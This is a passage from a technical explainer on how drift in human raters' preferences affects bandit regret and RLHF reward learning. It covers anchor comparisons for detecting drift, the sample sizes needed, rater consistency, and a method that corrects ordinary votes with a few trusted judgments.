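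Tracking becomes possible under two conditions on how margins combine. A margin is the win probability minus a half. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's margin over C to be at least as large as each of the other two margins. The stochastic triangle inequality requires that margin to be no larger than the sum of the other two. The counterexample violates the triangle inequality because two tiny margins combine into the largest possible margin.

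Bradley-Terry models meet both conditions. If A leads B by 1.2 logits and B leads C by 1.2, each wins 76.9% of the time, a margin of 26.9 points over 50%. A then leads C by 2.4 logits and wins 91.7% of the time. Its margin of 41.7 points is larger than either of the other two margins but smaller than their sum, 53.8. Combining the votes of people with different tastes can break the conditions, as it does for the three groups whose combined preferences form a cycle.

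Under both conditions, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{K(\tilde L+1)T}\,\log^3 T$, where $\tilde L$ is the unknown number of significant shifts. It always compares a current candidate with a randomly chosen rival, which takes fewer votes than comparing all pairs. For four shifts in the example, the bound is again about 2,200, ignoring the logarithms.

### Agents that learn from corrections

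Personalized assistants can learn much faster because users can tell them what went wrong. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) study an agent that keeps a written memory of each user's preferences. It can ask a question before acting and update its memory afterwards if the user corrects it. They prove that if a user's preferences change at most $S$ times, an agent that updates after its first error following each change makes about $S$ mistakes. An agent that never learns from corrections makes mistakes in a constant fraction of rounds.

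Four changes would thus lead to about four mistakes, compared with about 2,200 units of regret for the dueling bandit. The difference comes mostly from the assumption that a correction reveals the right action, whereas a vote only reveals which of two options won, and chance affects the result. The proof also assumes that the agent's information points to one action in every round, so it does not cover requests that are ambiguous from the start.

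Liang and colleagues tested the agent with language models that simulated users whose preferences changed partway through. In household tasks after the change, agents that learned from corrections succeeded 68.3% of the time, compared with 44.8% for agents with no memory and 35.7% for agents that only asked questions beforehand. An outdated memory was worse than none because the agents were confident in it and stopped asking. In an online shopping test, the outdated memory still helped. Agents that learned from corrections succeeded 66.9% of the time, those that only asked beforehand 56.0%, and those with no memory 27.0%.

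The tests treated each user's new preferences as correct. Under the same rule, an agent would overwrite an accurate memory if a user was tired or had misread the answer, and this would count as success under the theory.

### Versions for language models

In a contextual bandit, the best option depends on the situation, such as the user or the prompt. *PEARL*, the method for forgetting only some users' preferences, includes a proof that once some users' preferences reverse, the regret of a model that has stopped learning grows in proportion to time. Suppose 10 of 100 users change, and each poor choice adds 0.2 to the regret. Each user appears about 100 times over the next 10,000 rounds, so the regret is about 200, and over 20,000 rounds it is about 400. The paper also proves that no fixed rate of exploration is best both when preferences stay the same and when some users change.

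*ATLAS* (2026) applies dynamic regret to a version of DPO that replaces the reference model during training. In a Bradley-Terry bandit with drifting preferences, regular replacement can keep average regret falling, whereas a fixed reference can cause an error that grows in proportion to time. The paper describes its analysis as deliberately simplified, since it omits parts of the actual training procedure, including the check that decides whether to accept a new reference. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) likewise measures its recommender against the best item for the user at each moment.

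*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) is the closest work to collecting data for a reward model, but it does not model changing preferences. It uses a neural network to choose which comparisons to send to people, so that fewer are needed. The network estimates one unknown reward function from all the votes, so if preferences drifted, it would average the old and new ones, as the standard loss does.

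### A perfect score when raters drift

In the running example, an algorithm with no dynamic regret shows only longer responses from the second batch on. That is right under reading B. Under reading A the two responses are equally good, so the example shows no harm. It would show harm if the shorter response were really 0.4 logits better and the raters' liking for length grew as before. The longer response's apparent lead in the four batches would then be −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

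The table gives the total regret over 1,000 rounds per batch for three algorithms that always show two responses of the same length. The algorithm that follows the raters switches to longer responses in the third batch. The last column measures regret against the raters' original preference, which is the stable preference here.

| Responses shown | Dynamic regret | Static regret | Regret against the stable preference |
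|---|---|---|---|
| Always shorter | 289 | 190 | 0 |
| Always longer | 99 | 0 | 395 |
| Whatever raters currently prefer | 0 | −99 | 197 |

The algorithm that follows the raters has zero dynamic regret, although it shows the worse response in half of the rounds. The one that always shows the better response has the highest dynamic regret. Drift can also make ANACONDA restart and discard the early votes, which are the only ones that reflect sound judgment.

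Static regret does not solve the problem, because its benchmark is the option that did best across all the votes, including the biased ones. Here that is the longer response. Static regret is negative in the last row because following the raters beats any fixed choice. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) uses a similar fixed benchmark, the option with the highest Borda score over the period, and proves that the best achievable regret is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Like the pooled fit, this benchmark is based on average preferences.

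### Measuring against a stable preference

To reward a stable signal, the benchmark must use scores that do not move with the raters. Let $r$ be the stable preference signal and $a^*$ the option with the highest score under it. The regret to minimize is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tfrac12\Big[\sigma\big(r(a^*)-r(a_t)\big)+\sigma\big(r(a^*)-r(b_t)\big)-1\Big].$$

The algorithm still has to learn about $r$ from the drifting raters' biased votes, a problem researchers call learning under corruption. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) assumes fixed true preferences and lets an adversary alter the results of some comparisons. Its algorithm's regret against the true Condorcet winner exceeds its regret on the altered results by at most $C$, the total amount of alteration.

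Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, come closer to the model of attribute bias. They add an error to the logit of each vote and measure regret against the true scores. The error may depend on the options, but its size must shrink over time at least as fast as $t^{\rho-1}$, for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. They justify this assumption with evidence that people learn their own preferences as they use a system.

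They prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\max(\sqrt T, T^{\rho})$, even if it knows $\rho$. Over 100,000 rounds, $T^{\rho}$ is about 316 for $\rho=0.5$, the same as $\sqrt T$, so errors that fade this quickly do not change the order of the bound. For $\rho=0.8$, $T^{\rho}$ is 10,000. For $\rho=1$, the error need not shrink, and regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

In reading A, the bias instead starts at zero and grows. Only $\rho=1$ allows a bias that keeps growing or stays high, and then the guarantee is useless. The assumption would suit new raters who start out preferring longer responses and lose that preference with practice.

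Having more raters vote on each comparison does not remove a bias that they share. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers $M$ sources, such as raters or other models, that judge each comparison. Each source's win probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most $\omega$ over the whole period. The paper gives an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T/M}+\omega$ and proves that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on $\omega$ in the worst case. An algorithm that pools all the votes as if they were unbiased can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt T$, up to the maximum possible regret.

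In the modified example, the raters' win probabilities differ from the true ones by 0, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.29 in the four batches, so $\omega$ is about 585 over 4,000 rounds. Ignoring constants, the regret due to chance is about 63 with one rater per comparison and 20 with ten. The other 585 does not change with the number of raters.

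## Repeating old comparisons to measure drift

An anchor comparison is a fixed pair of responses that raters judge again in several batches. Because the responses stay the same, output shift can't explain a change in votes. If the longer response gets a larger share of votes in later batches, either the same raters are judging differently or the pool of raters has changed.

Suppose longer responses win half the time in the first batch and 76.9% of the time in the fourth, a rise of 1.2 logits, but the fourth batch contains only new responses. The developer asks the fourth batch's raters to judge some pairs from the first. If the longer response still wins half of those, the raters have not changed and the new long responses are better than the old ones. If it wins 76.9%, the change in the raters accounts for the whole rise. If it wins 59.9%, the change in the raters accounts for 0.4 logits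 and the new responses account for the other 0.8, assuming the raters' added preference for length is the same on old and new pairs. The same check on Llama 2 could have shown whether near-ties became more common because the responses improved or because the raters became less attentive.

Other ambiguities need other data:

| Possible explanations | Data that can tell them apart |
|---|---|
| The responses changed, or the raters did | Votes on the same pairs in several batches |
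| Raters like length more, or they judge more sharply | Repeated pairs of equal length in which one answer is clearly better |
| Individual raters changed, or different people now vote | Repeated pairs, with the identity of each rater |
| Raters drifted, or people want something new | A standard from outside the votes |

### How many judgments it takes

The number of repeats depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. If the longer response's true share of wins moves from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the standard formula for the number of votes in each batch is

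$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's power). In the running example, the share rises from 50% in the first batch to 59.9% in the second. The numerator is 7.84 × (0.250 + 0.240), or 3.84, and the denominator is 0.0987², or 0.00974, so each batch needs about 395 judgments. The table gives the number of judgments needed for other changes.

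| Liking for length (logits) | Longer response wins | Judgments needed in each batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50.0% to 55.0% | 1,570 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 50.0% to 59.9% | 395 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 69.0% to 76.9% | 500 |
| 0 to 1.2 | 50.0% to 76.9% | 47 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many votes. With 1,000 votes per batch, 395 anchor votes are about 40% of the budget, and repeating them in each of the three later batches takes 1,185 of the 4,000 votes. Comparing only the first batch with the fourth takes 47 votes in each, but the developer then learns about the drift only after collecting all the data. Weekly tests with a 5% false-positive rate would also raise two or three false alarms a year even if the raters never changed.

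### How consistently raters repeat themselves

Raters often give a different answer the second time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one that used personal information about them and one that did not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated one response much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their reward model, though with so few judgments the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

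A rater with fixed preferences who picks her favored response 80% of the time repeats her choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, so a 68% repeat rate does not mean that anyone's preferences changed. To detect drift, a developer has to look at the direction of the changed answers. If they favor longer responses about as often as shorter ones, they are probably noise, but if most of them move toward longer responses, the raters have drifted or come to want something new.

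Having the same raters repeat the same pairs also reduces the number of judgments the test needs, because stable differences between pairs and between raters cancel out. If 32% of answers change from one batch to the next, about 255 pairs judged twice are enough to detect the move from 50% to 59.9%.

The kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues measured noise directly by showing participants the same six pairs twice in every session. Little can change within a session, so the rate of changed answers there is a baseline for the rate between sessions. Answers were less stable among people who weighed more features. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller study with up to ten sessions, used three pairs on which almost everyone would agree and three controversial ones. Anchor pairs for a reward model could use the same mix, since errors on easy pairs point to carelessness,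 while answers on close pairs are the most sensitive to small changes in preference.

Dropout can also bias the results. Of the 1,227 people who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions. If careless raters tend to leave, those who remain will look steadier than the full group that cast the original votes.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were. The paper reports high stability on pairs repeated after a substantial delay. The study also included pairs of identical responses, which received the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. Identical pairs can catch raters who don't read the responses, but they can't detect drift such as a growing preference for length, because both responses are equally long.

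Consistency also doesn't show that a rater is answering the right question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass every retest. They also found that removing the least consistent raters from public data flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

### Recognition and age

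If raters recognize a repeated pair, they may copy their earlier answer, which hides drift. Suppose 30% of the second-batch votes in the running example are copies from the first batch. The longer response then wins 56.9% of the repeats instead of 59.9%, and the measured drift falls from 0.40 to 0.28 logits. Keswani and colleagues tried to prevent this by shuffling the patients' sides and the order of their features each time. A developer can reverse the order of the two responses, hide anchors among new pairs, and leave several weeks between repeats. Giving old pairs to raters who have not seen them rules out copying, but the developer must then assign raters at random or correct for differences between them.

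A developer can check a rater's consistency without repeating pairs. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking whether a rater's choices are transitive, meaning that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The paper presents the theory and leaves the evaluation to future work. Within one batch, the check would miss a length bias, since a rater who always picks the longer response makes transitive choices.

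Spreading the three comparisons over several batches fixes this. Suppose A is long, B and C are short, and all three are equally good. Raters compare A with B in the first batch, B with C in the second, and C with A in the fourth. The log odds that the first-named response wins are 0, 0 and −1.2. In a Bradley-Terry model with fixed scores, the three log odds would add up to zero, so a total of −1.2 reveals the drift even though no pair appears twice. The total combines the errors of three estimates, so detecting drift this way takes more votes than repeating a pair directly.

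Anchors also become less useful with age. A correct answer about law or software can become wrong, and raters who then switch to the newer answer are right to do so. Old pairs may also stop resembling what the chatbot writes now. If first-batch answers were all under 200 words and current ones run to 1,000, votes on the old pairs are weak evidence of how raters judge the longer answers.

Some anchors can be replaced in every batch to keep them current, as long as neighboring batches still share some. However, error then accumulates from batch to batch. With 395 votes on each set of anchors in each batch, a direct comparison of the first and fourth batches has a standard error of about 0.16 logits. Adding up three separately estimated changes between neighboring batches instead raises it to about 0.26. A developer could keep a few timeless pairs, such as arithmetic explanations, for the whole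 project and rotate the rest.

### When working conditions shift many raters at once

Anchors are most useful when all the raters change together, because averaging and agreement checks miss such a change. In their audit framework, last revised in September 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain shifts raters' judgments. They suggest that it could affect a rater's mood, attention and self-control, and that it could come from distressing prompts in the comparison work or carry over from content moderation for the same vendor. Raters at one vendor often share schedules, pay and material, so strain could move their judgments in the same direction.

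The framework makes five predictions:

1. The longer raters work with distressing material, the more they prefer responses that validate the user unconditionally.
2. Chatbots trained on such votes show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual ones.
3. Chatbots whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. When a user is in distress, affected chatbots validate far more than they suggest coping strategies or other help.
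5. On prompts at the border between emotional support and safety, they lean toward support instead of a formulaic refusal.

Only the first prediction concerns the raters' own choices, and testing it requires data that companies don't publish. The other four concern chatbots, whose style has many other causes, including deliberate design. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this and list results that would weaken the hypothesis, such as vote shares that stay constant over time after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes.

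The framework is a hypothesis and a protocol, with no results yet. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and little of it directly concerns people who compare chatbot responses. The planned pilot would test whether the measurements work by measuring emotional style in three training stages of one public model, Tulu 3 8B, with 200 prompts and five responses to each. It could not show an effect of strain on human raters, because GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons for the preference-tuning stage.

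A company could test the first prediction by randomly assigning raters to a block of distressing or neutral work and showing both groups the same anchor pairs before and after it. Because the pairs are fixed, a difference between the groups could not come from a change in the material.

Shared conditions also make the earlier sample sizes too small, because the formula behind them treats votes as independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the Kish design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of judgments in a cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. If each batch uses different raters who cast 20 anchor votes each, a correlation of 0.05 raises the required number of votes from 395 to about 770 per batch. These correlations are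 only illustrations, since nobody has measured them directly for preference raters. The design effect also doesn't account for a bad week that affects every rater, so a developer who finds a difference between two batches should check whether it persists in a third.

### Telling drift from a change in what people want

Suppose the longer response's share of the votes on the anchors in the running example rises from 50% to 76.9%. That rules out output shift but fits readings A and B equally well, because the developer can't tell from the votes how much of a shared preference is bias and needs some other standard to judge that.

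Checkable correctness is the least controversial standard. The developer can repeat pairs in which a short answer is right and a longer one is wrong. If correctness adds 2 logits to the preference for an answer, raters choose the right answer 88% of the time in the first batch. In the fourth, their preference for length cancels 1.2 of those logits, and they choose it only 69% of the time. Most people would count the extra errors as drift, even if they enjoy long explanations. But correctness doesn't help decide how much to reward length when both answers are right, as in the running example.

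The developer could ask experts, or some of the same raters, to judge those pairs again with plenty of time and no quota. About 47 slow judgments and 47 ordinary ones are enough to distinguish an even split from 76.9%. An even split among the slow judges would support reading A, and a strong preference for the longer answer would support reading B. However, Keswani and colleagues found that people who took longer were somewhat less consistent, perhaps because they were less sure. Experts may also have different preferences from the chatbot's users.

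Otherwise, someone has to decide how much an attribute should count. Ferrara and colleagues describe two ways to do this in bias-adjusted DPO. One keeps the attribute as common after training as it was in the reference model. The other sets a target rate, such as half of all responses, and searches for the reward offset that produces it. They used the second method to restore equal rates in a model that DPO had biased. They call the choice between the two normative and say that the labels do not determine it.

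Suppose the reference model writes the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, and the penalty strength is 0.5. The decision about the rate then fixes the reward gap:

| Decision | Reward gap (logits) | Longer response after training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reference rate | 0 | 60% |
| Target of 50% | −0.20 | 50% |
| Target of 80% | 0.49 | 80% |
| Adopt the fourth batch's preference | 1.20 | 94% |

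Under reading A, the reference rate gives the right gap, but it also preserves any bias toward length that the reference model already had. A target avoids this, but someone has to justify the number. Even a developer who believes reading B might want a target, because raters who pick the longer response 76.9% of the time do not necessarily want a chatbot that writes it 94% of the time (last row).

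### Correcting many votes with a few trusted ones

A developer who can get trusted judgments for only some pairs can use them to correct the labels on the rest. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) develop such a method in *ABC-Align*, using a small set of human labels to correct cheap labels from a language model. For drift, the raters' ordinary votes replace the language model's labels, and slow expert judgments replace the human labels.

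The method needs both kinds of label on the small set and only cheap labels on the large one. It combines the training gradients from these three sources, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with shares of wins. Let $y_n$ be the longer response's share among the trusted labels, $f_n$ its share among the cheap labels on the same $n$ pairs, and $f_N$ its share among the cheap labels on the large set. The estimate is

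$$\hat p = (1-a-b)\,f_n + a\,y_n + b\,f_N.$$

If the cheap labels differ from the trusted ones by $B$ on average, the estimate is off by $(1-a)B$. Earlier methods set $a=1$, which removes the bias. Their error then depends mostly on the small number of trusted labels, and more cheap labels barely reduce it. Frankel and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for less noise. When cheap labels are plentiful, the best weight is

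$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n},$$

where $S$ is the part of the variance in the trusted labels that the cheap labels cannot explain. The method relies on the trusted labels when the cheap ones are badly biased and on the cheap labels when trusted ones are very scarce.

In the second batch of the running example under reading A, ordinary raters pick the longer response 59.9% of the time, while trusted judges split evenly, so $B$ is 0.099 and $S$ is 0.25. The table gives the typical error in the estimated share, in percentage points, for two sizes of trusted set.

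| Trusted judgments | Weight $a$ | Ordinary votes only | Trusted judgments only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 9.9 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The combined estimate is better than either source alone, assuming the developer knows $B$, which ten judgments would estimate very roughly. The advantage is small with 100 trusted judgments, because in this example an ordinary vote on a pair does not help predict the trusted vote. If some responses were clearly better than others, the two kinds of vote would agree more often and the advantage would be larger.

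A developer could apply this correction batch by batch, but each batch would need its own trusted judgments. The theory assumes that the trusted and ordinary samples come from the same distribution and that one fixed labeling function supplies the ordinary labels. Raters who drift violate the second assumption. If all the trusted judgments came from the first batch, the method would measure no bias and leave the later drift uncorrected. If they were spread over the four batches, it would measure the average bias of 14 percentage points, which is too large for the first two batches and too small for the last two.

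For reward models and DPO, Frankel and colleagues adjust $a$ and $b$ gradually during training, and their guarantee compares this method with the best fixed pair of weights. In reinforcement learning, the model's responses change at every step, so they instead recompute the weights each time from fresh trusted samples. Rater drift is a similar problem, and the natural equivalent would be to recompute the weights for each batch of votes.

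The correction adopts the trusted judges' standard. Experts following the original instructions might split evenly, and the method would then remove most of the preference for longer responses, as reading A requires. If the judges were instead current users who picked the longer response 76.9% of the time, $B$ in the fourth batch would be zero, and the method would leave the ordinary votes unchanged.
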